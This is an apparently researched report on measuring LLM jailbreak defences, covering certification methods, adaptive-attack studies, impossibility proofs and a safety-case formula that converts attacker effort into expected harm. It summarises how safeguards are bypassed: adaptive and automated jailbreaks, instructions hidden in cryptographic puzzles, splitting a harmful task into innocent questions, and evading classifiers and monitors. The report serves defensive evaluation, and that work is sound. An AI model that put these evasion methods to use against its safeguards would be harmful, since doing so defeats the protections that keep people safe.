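Noise of this kind has no obvious equivalent for text, because a letter can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason the image guarantee doesn't transfer to language models. Researchers working on text usually count the characters or tokens an attacker adds or changes.

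Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved a guarantee for harmful requests with extra text added. Their erase-and-check procedure deletes tokens from a prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose a library's filter flags "Who is the murderer?" as a request for a spoiler. If a reader adds up to 20 tokens to the end, one of the shortened versions will be the original question, and the filter will flag it.

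The guaranteed detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on harmful requests with no added text. The filter caught 92 percent of a standard set of harmful requests when the researchers used the language model Llama 2, and 100 percent when they trained a small classifier instead. Those figures hold for any added text within the length limit. The procedure labelled 97 to 98 percent of harmless prompts correctly when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end.

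Checking 20 shortened versions is easy, but there are far more versions to check if the attacker can scatter the extra tokens through the prompt. A prompt of 100 tokens with up to five scattered additions would need about 79 million checks. The test also used blunt harmful requests, from a collection called AdvBench. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, dropped AdvBench from their experiments because models with no added defence already refused almost everything in it.

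SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, is closer to the image method. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its original certificate relied on the assumption that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two small models and found that the jailbreaks' success rate fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. They replaced the assumption with one in which a jailbreak fails with a probability that the user chooses. For one model and one kind of attack, changing six characters was enough to make at least 95 percent of attempts fail.

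The revised certificate is more realistic, but its mathematical guarantee now rests on a statistical estimate, because the six characters come from a curve that the researchers fitted to known attacks. They also assume that the attacker can't adjust the text in response to the random changes.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, proved guarantees that don't depend on how known attacks behave. When they used GPT-4o as the safety detector, they could certify its verdict against about two changed tokens on average. The average was 6.4 tokens for a smaller detector in a separate test, where the attacker could change only a set region at the end of the prompt. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt, as real attackers can.

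A larger radius wouldn't solve the problem, because distance between texts is a poor guide to meaning. "Tell me who the murderer is" and "Don't tell me who the murderer is" differ by one word but call for opposite responses. Answering "Which guest would a jury convict?" would reveal the same secret as answering the first sentence, though the two share no words. To cover every rewording of a harmful request, a certificate based on distance alone would also have to cover a vast number of harmless requests.

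In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty of certifying robustness to what a language model is required to do. An image classifier should call a picture a cat only if it shows a cat, so researchers can reasonably study small changes to pictures of cats. But a language model should never give instructions for a weapon, whatever the prompt, so a certificate would have to cover all possible text.

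Some newer work still makes strong claims. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general and reports that its own method works against both established and adaptive attacks. A buyer would need to ask which inputs the guarantee covers.

### What a thousand failed attacks prove

Testers who can't enclose every attack in a defined set of inputs can still take a sample. Suppose they draw n attacks at random from some collection and all of them fail. If the true success rate were p, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

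(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For n = 1,000, the limit is 0.3 percent. If the true rate were any higher, 1,000 straight failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Cohen and colleagues use the same bound when every noisy copy of an image gets the same label. A stopping rule based on confidence uses it in reverse, starting from a chosen limit to find n.

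A limit of 0.3 percent still allows 3,000 successes in a million attempts, and testers can easily calculate a limit that is too low. Suppose they try each of 50 wordings on 20 novels, making 1,000 requests. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the wording, they have only about 50 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 6 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

Even with perfect independence, the bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose one wording in 100,000 reliably makes the library chatbot reveal any ending. A random sample of 1,000 wordings will miss it 99 percent of the time, and the testers will correctly report that the average success rate is below 0.3 percent. But a reader who finds that wording will succeed every time. An adaptive attacker looks for such exceptions and may be able to use each refusal to narrow the search.

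Testers can partly address this by counting each attacker's whole campaign as one trial. All 183 people in Anthropic's first bounty failed to find a universal jailbreak. If their efforts were independent, this result puts an upper limit of about 1.6 percent on the chance that another person from the same pool would succeed in a similar amount of time. At that limit, about five of the 339 people in the later public challenge would be expected to succeed. One did, against a revised system. People who accept a bounty invitation are also not a random sample of those who might misuse a model.

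### Defences that failed, and some that have held

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences with adaptive attacks. The defences included extra instructions, special training, filters and hidden test signals. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. A filter called PIGuard did comparatively well but still let through 71 percent of attacks.

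The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, people collectively succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69 percent of them. A defence that survives automated testing may therefore still fail against people.

Much of this evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. The two defences aimed mainly at jailbreaks did no better, with attack success rates of 98 and 100 percent. The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their results show that the published claims of near-zero failure were wrong, but they do not show whether a criminal with a small budget would have succeeded.

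Bayoumi and colleagues allowed far fewer attack attempts, ten per harmful request. They tested several lightweight defences on two small open-weight models, including a layered defence that adds warnings to each prompt and then has the model check its own answer. The table gives their results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and two results from Nasr and colleagues.

| Defence and type of attack | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attackers | Tested by |
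|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt injection | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign, prompt injection | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| No defence, jailbreaks | 34.0% | 74.3% | Bayoumi and colleagues |
| Spotlighting, jailbreaks | 20.3% | 56.7% | Bayoumi and colleagues |
| Layered defence, jailbreaks | 9.7% | 45.0% | Bayoumi and colleagues |

The layered defence was still the best of those tested, but it refused 19.6 percent of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, about twice as many as the undefended model. Most of the attackers' gain came from trying again. In a sample of 100 harmful requests, attackers who never saw the model's replies still beat the layered defence on 41. This suggests that a provider can't rely on hiding its defences' responses.

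The best-defended commercial systems have also failed. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports an automated attack that produced universal biological jailbreaks for about $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and about $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

A failed attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues attacked four defences that involve no randomness and found that they protected at most 2 percent of prompts. Three randomised defences appeared to protect between 62 and 88 percent. The researchers doubt the higher figures because their attackers could add enough text to change a request's meaning entirely. They think the randomness made weaknesses harder for the attack to find without removing them. A mathematical guarantee helps here, even if its radius is only two tokens, because it gives a lower limit on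 robustness that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

Some newer defences have done better. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector tested against three attacks designed to evade it. Each attack both jailbroke the model and escaped detection at most 19 percent of the time, compared with an average of 74 percent against earlier detectors. But the detector's own designers chose the attacks, and all three were versions of the same basic attack on an old model, Llama 2.

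Anthropic's successor to its Constitutional Classifiers has a stronger record, with no universal jailbreak found in more than 1,700 hours of testing. Cunningham and colleagues also report that bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on an intermediate version without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty result did not hold for all attackers.

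Small counts also make improvements hard to confirm. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on Anthropic's older design, and two in 226,000 attempts on the first version of the new one. The rate roughly halved, but if the two systems were equally robust and the attempts independent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would be in the newer system.

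Researchers have begun to change their tests in response. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports figures only from attackers who know the defence they face, and names the one defence that the researchers lacked the resources to test adaptively.

### What the impossibility results assume

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are language models that no fast prompt filter can protect. In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction in a cryptographic puzzle that takes a set amount of computation to open. The model can do enough computation to open the puzzle and read the instruction, but the filter can't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

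Deployed systems meet only some of the theorem's assumptions. Cryptographers generally believe that such puzzles exist. Filters also usually use much less compute than the models they protect, because a provider has to check every request. In one of Anthropic's systems, the more powerful of two classifiers came from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and protected the much larger Claude Opus 4.

However, the theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. That assumption only partly applies to Anthropic's newest system, which includes classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it answers. The theorem also requires a model that would open the puzzle and follow the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived, and they don't show that any deployed model behaves this way. But they argue that contrived weaknesses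 have become real ones before, as in 2016, when a thief used a supposedly theoretical flaw to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

They prove a similar result for filters that check answers, even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The result applies when judging whether an answer is harmful is very hard, as it might be for a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Plain instructions for making a known poison would be much easier to judge, so the theorem gives little reason to think that filters must fail against the most obvious kinds of misuse.

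*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, 2026) studies safety training that makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. Most deployed models fit this assumption, since they normally give every possible next token some probability. In Dutt's experiments on a range of models, more filtering reduced the rate of harmful output, but the rate always levelled off above zero. The practical importance depends on how high the remaining rate is, because an answer that appears once in 10³⁰ attempts is no use to an attacker.

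Another limit is that an attacker can divide a harmful task into harmless parts. A reader might learn the murderer's identity by asking the library chatbot several questions about the last chapter, none of which asks for the ending. Rando and colleagues cite 2024 work by Glukhov and colleagues on dividing harmful requests this way. This assumes that the safeguard judges each question separately and that the attacker can put the answers together. A classifier that reads whole conversations weakens the first assumption, but a provider can't see questions asked elsewhere. The second assumption often fails for novices, who may not know which questions to ask.

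### What to ask for instead of a perfect defence

Rando and colleagues make the best case that certification is a category mistake. A proof needs a precise property and a precise set of inputs. For jailbreaks, the inputs are all possible text, and the property is the absence of "harmful" content, which testers usually leave to another language model to judge. Nobody has defined that property, so better mathematics can't prove that a model has it. Meeting a demand for safeguards that cannot be bypassed, such as the White House's, would require such a proof. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can do harm, because a buyer who trusts one may see no need for other protections.

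Developers can certify a narrower property than robustness, but it may not rule out the harm they want to prevent. For example, a library that doesn't want its chatbot to spoil novels could compare every answer with the books and guarantee that the chatbot never prints a sentence from a last chapter. The chatbot could still reveal the murderer in its own words.

Supporters of bounded claims reply that nobody expects a lock to come with a proof of perfect security. UL, an American testing company, rates some safes by whether skilled testers with specified tools can break in within 15 or 30 minutes. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) also defends bounded mathematical guarantees. It argues that resistance to small input changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and that proofs end the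 cycle of defences being proposed and then broken, at least for the attacks they cover.

A useful bounded claim has to specify the attacker, the budget, the level of access, the harm, the definition of success and the version of the system. For example, a developer might say that five specialists with grey-box access and 100 hours each found no jailbreak that let the released version complete a multi-step cyberattack. FAR.AI's lower bounds on the cost of a jailbreak are claims of this kind. The developer's statement would still be true if an adaptive attacker succeeded with 200 hours, but a reader would be wrong to take it to mean that the system is secure.

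AISI's automated attack is consistent with this view. AISI notes that Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to resist attackers with less skill and smaller budgets, and that AISI's attack took months to develop. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. The first attacker would therefore have to invest far more than the $330 it costs to run the attack. But a bounded claim can suddenly stop being true if someone publishes a finished jailbreak.

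This is why some researchers prioritise detecting and quickly repairing breaks over preventing the first one. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes an imbalance in which attackers learn from every attempt while most defences stay the same, and proposes a defence that learns from the attacks it encounters. AISI likewise recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. AISI's attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and AISI developed and ran it on accounts exempt from bans. AISI expects that repeated warnings would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts.

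On this view, a developer should measure how long it takes to notice and fix a jailbreak as carefully as how long it takes to find one. If attackers use a jailbreak 20 times a day, fixing it after two days allows 40 uses, while fixing it after 30 days allows 600. However, monitors also need to be tested against adaptive attackers. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a case study on how the choice of attacks in a test can undermine claims that monitors are reliable. Some weaknesses are also hard to fix. AISI warns that improving the classifiers alone may not stop its attack, because the attack is a general method for finding new jailbreaks.

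For release decisions, bounded robustness claims combined with measured detection and repair times are more useful than a general certificate, because testers can check them and later evidence can prove them wrong. How much the claims matter relative to the response times depends on the harm. A cyberattack often takes many requests over hours or days, which gives the provider time to intervene. In biology, a few complete answers could be enough to enable harm, and the provider can't take them back by fixing the jailbreak, so resistance to the first jailbreak matters much more.

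## Turning attacker effort into an estimate of harm

Suppose a developer establishes that a skilled tester needs 100 hours to jailbreak its model. To decide whether to release the model, the developer still has to estimate how many people would spend that long, what they could do afterwards, and what they could have done without the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed public method for making these estimates. Three of its six authors worked at AISI.

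The method applies to a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, so as published it doesn't cover experts or governments. The developer has to show that the safeguarded model adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm, measured in deaths or money.

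### AISI's five steps

The method adds numbers to a general five-step procedure that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had proposed three months earlier in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

| Step | What the developer does | What Clymer and colleagues put in this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the requirement | Specifies what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers it has in mind | A limit on the expected harm that novices add by using the model |
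| 2. Plan the safeguards | Lists the measures that restrict access, block harmful use and keep the other measures working | Identity checks, refusal training, classifiers, bans, a bounty and daily patches |
| 3. Gather evidence | Tests the safeguards, with outsiders running or reviewing some of the work | Red-team results, converted into expected harm |
| 4. Plan regular reassessment | Decides how to keep testing as new jailbreaks appear | Continuous testing, with repairs within a month |
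| 5. Decide | Judges whether the evidence and the plan meet the requirement | A written safety case |

The five steps in the principles don't specify how much robustness is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one way to decide this. If developers can translate a measurement of robustness into a level of risk, they can set a threshold in advance and compare each model with it.

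### From red-team sessions to a curve

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need at each stage. Red-teamers then try to get the model to fulfill these requests, in any order, while the developer records the time they spend. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).

This produces a curve for each red-teamer that plots requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards. In the library example, one reader might obtain an ending every two hours and have all 20 after 40 hours. Another might get nothing for 15 hours and then find a universal jailbreak that reveals all 20 within minutes. The first reader looks more successful if the testers record only the time to the first ending, but the second finishes in less than half the time.

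A real attacker could rarely use a new jailbreak for all their requests at once. Someone who works on a project for months needs only a few answers a day, and the developer may patch the jailbreak by the next morning. To reproduce these conditions, the imagined developer patches the test system every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

The developer measures the effect of account bans separately. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use. If getting a new account takes two days and a red-teamer would have lost five accounts, the developer adds ten days to that person's curve.

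Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test. If the red team is lazy or unskilled, the result will make evasion look harder than it is. Clymer and colleagues therefore want contractors to earn a bonus for getting past the safeguards and to own no shares in the company, because shareholders gain if the launch goes ahead.

### From time to harm

An attempt, in this method, is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks. The expected harm per year is

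R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The formula multiplies the chance of success at each length of attempt by the share of attackers who would keep going that long. The integral adds these products, which gives the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts per year and the damage from each success gives the harm per year.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | Risk, the expected harm per year |
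| a | Expected number of attempts per year |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt |
| t | Time an attacker spends on an attempt |
| f(t) | How attackers' willingness to spend time is distributed |
| p(t) | Chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it |
| p_none, p_pre, p_post | That chance with no model, with an unguarded model and with a safeguarded model |
| r | Number of harmful requests the attacker has had fulfilled so far |
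| Q | Requests per day that an attacker would make of an unguarded model |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests fulfilled |
| U | Uplift, the harm per year that the safeguarded model adds |

Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model:

U = R_post − R_none

The paper's printed formula for R_none contains p_pre, but by the paper's definitions it should contain p_none. Anyone who copied the misprint would compare the safeguarded model with the unguarded one, so even weak safeguards would seem to make the world safer than if the model had never existed.

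The red-team curves enter the calculation through a third formula:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker would make two requests a day to an unguarded model, finishing 60 requests in 30 days. If evading the safeguards for those 60 requests takes another 30 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the chance of success that the unguarded model would have given after 30. The safeguards reduce harm because some attackers will give up before then, and the others will have made less progress by the time they stop. The paper treats E(r) as a random quantity because some people find jailbreaks faster than others, but this example uses a single value to show how the formula works.

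### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Attackers spend 78 days on average, and none spends less than 30. If every attempt succeeded, the harm would be aD = 1,000 units per year. Each day of work adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success without a model and 0.05 points with an unguarded one.

With no model, the average attempt has a 0.78 percent chance of success, and the risk is 7.8 units per year. An unguarded model raises the chance to 3.9 percent and the risk to 39. If evading the safeguards doubles the time needed, the risk falls by half to 19.5. The safeguarded model's uplift is 19.5 − 7.8, or 11.7 units per year.

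Suppose the developer will tolerate an uplift of no more than 2. The risk then has to stay below 9.8, which is about a quarter of 39, so each day of useful work must take attackers about four days. The pass mark is therefore about three days of evasion per useful day.

A delay that attackers face only once reduces the risk much less. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes five hours to find, about 0.6 of a working day, and then keeps working. The average attacker still has more than 77 days of unguarded help, and the risk is about 38.7. But if the developer patches the jailbreak every night and the attacker spends five hours each morning finding a new one, the attacker has only three hours of an eight-hour day left for useful work, and the risk drops to 14.6.

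| Situation | Risk per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 7.8 | 0 |
| Unguarded model | 39.0 | 31.2 |
| Five hours of evasion, once | 38.7 | 30.9 |
| 30 days of evasion, once | 24.0 | 16.2 |
| One day of evasion per useful day | 19.5 | 11.7 |
| Five hours of evasion every working day | 14.6 | 6.8 |
| Three days of evasion per useful day | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| Four days of evasion per useful day | 7.8 | 0 |

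If an attacker needs to find only one jailbreak, the uplift is still eight times the tolerated level even when finding it takes a month. If attackers must spend more than four days on evasion for each useful day, they would do better without the model, and the developer should count the uplift as zero even though the formula gives a negative value.

Most published measurements of attacker effort, in hours or dollars, describe the first jailbreak. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for example, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which an attacker may have to pay only once. To estimate harm, a developer also needs to know how long a jailbreak keeps working and how many accounts an attacker loses while using it.

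The pass mark also depends on how much harm people will tolerate. In the example, a harm limit of 0.5 units would require about 3.7 days of evasion per useful day, and a limit of 10 would require only 1.2. The formulas convert any limit into a pass mark, but in practice companies and governments have to choose the limit.

### Three policies and a month for repairs

An estimate made before launch soon goes out of date, because far more people can look for jailbreaks once the public has the model. Clymer and colleagues give their imagined developer three continuing policies:

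- It tests the safeguards before launch and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
- It keeps testing for as long as the model is available. Red-teamers can spend months on an attack, search social media, and buy jailbreaks on the black market with the kind of budget a novice would have.
- If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the problem within a month, by restricting access to the model if nothing else works.

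The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need. To check whether it is short enough, the researchers simulated the safeguards suddenly failing. In the simulation, attackers start their attempts at random times. On a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on all attackers keep their existing progress and continue as fast as they would with an unguarded model. The researchers ran the simulation many times and recorded how the rate of successful attempts changed.

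With the illustrative inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because most attackers still had a lot of work to do when the jailbreak appeared. A developer that needed one month to respond would have two to spare. This is also why the safety case requires the risk forecast for a month from now to be below the threshold even if the safeguards fail today, so a model whose current risk is just under the threshold wouldn't pass.

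The result is much worse in the invented example. Suppose the safeguards stop the model from giving attackers any help, and then a jailbreak defeats them overnight. An attempt that ends five days later has had five days of unguarded help, enough to raise the annual rate of harm from 7.8 to 9.8 and use up the whole tolerated uplift. After 30 days, the uplift is 12. A developer with these numbers would have to finish its repairs within five days, and stronger safeguards before the jailbreak couldn't give it more time. The risk would rise more slowly if the early weeks of an attempt contributed little to its success, as they might in a project that begins with months of preparation.

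The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start. A famous jailbreak might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried, which would shorten the time available.

The repair period starts only when the developer notices the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are a much narrower group than the public, so the gap probably added far less risk than the same failure on the public service. But the safety case depends on safeguards staying in place throughout a deployment, and an eleven-month gap at a company with unusually elaborate safeguards is a reason to check continuously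 that they are running.

### Inputs that nobody knows well

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. In the invented example, the developer needs three days of evasion per useful day to keep the uplift below 2. That requirement would fall to 0.4 days if the true value of aD were 100 instead of 1,000, and rise to 3.9 days if it were 10,000. It would rise to seven days if an unguarded model added 0.1 percentage points per day instead of 0.05.

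For biological weapons, the obvious way to get such numbers is to ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3 percent. The median estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if there were also protections against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of customers who order synthetic DNA.

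These figures correspond roughly to R_none, R_pre and R_post. Counting only 100,000 deaths per epidemic, they come to 300, 1,250 and 400 expected deaths per year. The remaining uplift would be about 100 deaths per year, and somebody would have to decide whether that is acceptable. The survey doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the model safeguards, because the experts considered those safeguards and the DNA screening together.

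A later trial gave a rare chance to check this kind of judgement. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025, a few with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the results with forecasts that 77 people made beforehand.

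| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Virologists' median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 40% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. Only about five people in one group and four in the other succeeded, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. It also tested models that are now more than a year old. For the uplift model, the trial mainly shows that even specialists can badly misjudge p_none and p_pre.

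Developers can therefore learn more from trials than from surveys, and Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for human studies to become standard. Trials can measure how likely a novice is to succeed at a harmless substitute task, but not how many people want to cause a catastrophe or how long they would persist, so a and f(t) remain guesses.

### What the model leaves out

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the formulas. They concede that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose the formulas' inputs cautiously enough to compensate. The most questionable assumption is that an AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, while the number of attempts and the damage from each success stay fixed.

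Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that AI can increase risk through several factors at once. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack for the research organisation SaferAI. In their models, AI can change the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. All four factors contributed to the increase in risk, and none was the most important across the nine scenarios. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic similarly looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of real attackers' operations.

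In the invented example, suppose evasion doubles the time needed but the model also attracts 50% more attackers. The risk rises from 19.5 to about 29.3, and the uplift nearly doubles from 11.7 to 21.5. A developer that assumed a fixed number of attempts would miss almost half the uplift.

Murray and colleagues' figures are too imprecise to settle the matter. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, and language models playing experts supplied them for the other scenarios. The human experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts than about probabilities. Attackers publish little about their operations, particularly their failures, so there is little data to resolve such disagreements. The researchers recommend against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but think publishing them lets experts find out where they disagree.

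Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unguarded model. If each answer takes a day of evasion, a sensible attacker will use the model only for the hardest problems and look up everything else. If ten of 60 requests provide most of the benefit, the attacker needs only ten days of evasion instead of 60, and the safeguards reduce the risk by much less than the formula predicts. Letting red-teamers choose their own order doesn't fully correct for this, because they are likely to start with the requests that are easiest to fulfil.

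The formulas also treat attempts as independent, so only continuous testing would reveal that a published jailbreak had made evasion cheaper for everyone.

### Attacks that take days

The method works best for harms that take months to prepare. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice needs at least two weeks, which gives the developer time to patch jailbreaks, ban accounts and, in the worst case, withdraw the model. They leave faster attacks as an open problem.

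If an attack takes three days from start to finish, then attacks completed three days after a universal jailbreak appears will have had unguarded help throughout, so the risk will already have reached its unguarded level. A developer that takes a month to respond will leave it there for another 27 days. Fast attacks also weaken safeguards that rely on making attackers repeat their effort. An attacker who needs only three answers may get them all before the first nightly patch, in which case E(r) is almost entirely the time needed to find the first jailbreak.

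This limits the method's use in cybersecurity, where some attacks take hours and others take months. A developer could treat fast and slow attacks as separate threats, allowing a long repair period for the slow ones and setting a much higher pass mark for the first jailbreak for the fast ones. It would also need a separate set of test requests for each route to harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the easiest or most innocent-looking harmful tasks in a category, reasoning that attackers who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the others.

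### Whether jailbroken answers are as useful

Researchers call the loss of quality in jailbroken answers the jailbreak tax. If this loss were large, a developer could argue that attackers who get past the safeguards gain little, and could accept a lower pass mark for robustness.

The best evidence on recent models comes from Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths, using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and professional red-teamers. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

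More capable models lost less. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal score. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 percent when it could reason at length, and much of that came from one test about cloning DNA, on which it fell from 97 percent correct to 73 percent. On the other four tests, it lost an average of about three percentage points. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on all five tests than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker may therefore gain by switching from an older model to a new one, even when a jailbreak makes the new model worse.

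Attackers seem able to get past the classifiers and still get good answers. AISI's automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded Anthropic's classifiers on 92 to 100 percent of a small set of harmful requests and lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2 percent. Most of the other jailbreaks in the study don't defeat the current classifiers.

Longer tasks gave a different result. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training used software tools to do open-ended biology research. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40 percent, with losses ranging from under 2 percent to 76 percent. The researchers think a skilled attacker could adapt the jailbreaks to reduce these losses. OpenAI's automated search later found a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that caused almost no such loss.

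With no other safeguards, the tax would still leave the risk in the invented example far above the limit of 9.8. This assumes, crudely, that a jailbreak reduces the model's contribution to the attacker's daily chance of success by the same percentage as it reduces the model's test score. A 7.7 percent loss in score would then reduce the risk from 39 to 36.6, a 33.1 percent loss to 28.7, and a 40 percent loss to 26.5.

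Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for leading models not rely on a meaningful loss of ability. They studied only Claude models, and multiple-choice questions about harmless biology are an imperfect substitute for weapons work. But the trend is bad for defenders, and a developer that assumes no loss can only overestimate the harm. Clymer and colleagues' scale for scoring red-team answers already allows for a loss where testers observe one.

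### Use since 2025

No developer appears to have published a release decision that uses the whole calculation. In May 2025, the month the example safety case appeared, Anthropic reported on the stricter protections it had introduced for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The company found it "difficult to identify a quantitative or precise target" for how robust those protections should be. Its report included a trial of how much a recently discovered jailbreak helped people, which is direct evidence about one of the uplift model's inputs. A later Anthropic risk report examines how available highly effective universal jailbreaks are to the public and how the company deals with them.

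Developers therefore collect some of the right evidence without combining it into a single estimate. That may be prudent when the inputs are so uncertain. Publishing an estimate of 11.7 units of harm would encourage people to think it was more precise than it is. A company that chose a very cautious value for every input, meanwhile, might conclude that it could never release anything. Clymer and colleagues warn against such excessive caution, since evaluations that constantly raise false alarms would burden companies without making anyone safer.

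Leaving out the calculation is also a problem, because outsiders can't tell which assumption a decision depends on. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that developers report how easily attackers can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs once they do, separately for each major version of the service. With those figures and the time each developer takes to repair a jailbreak, an outside researcher could run the uplift model with several different guesses about attackers and check whether the decision to release is justified under all of them.

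## The pass marks developers set for themselves

Because there is no agreed calculation, each developer decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, and the largest have published frameworks that describe how. In these frameworks, the company first sets a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous without strong safeguards, and tests whether the model has it. If it does, staff strengthen the safeguards and collect evidence that they work. A person or committee then judges whether the evidence justifies a release.

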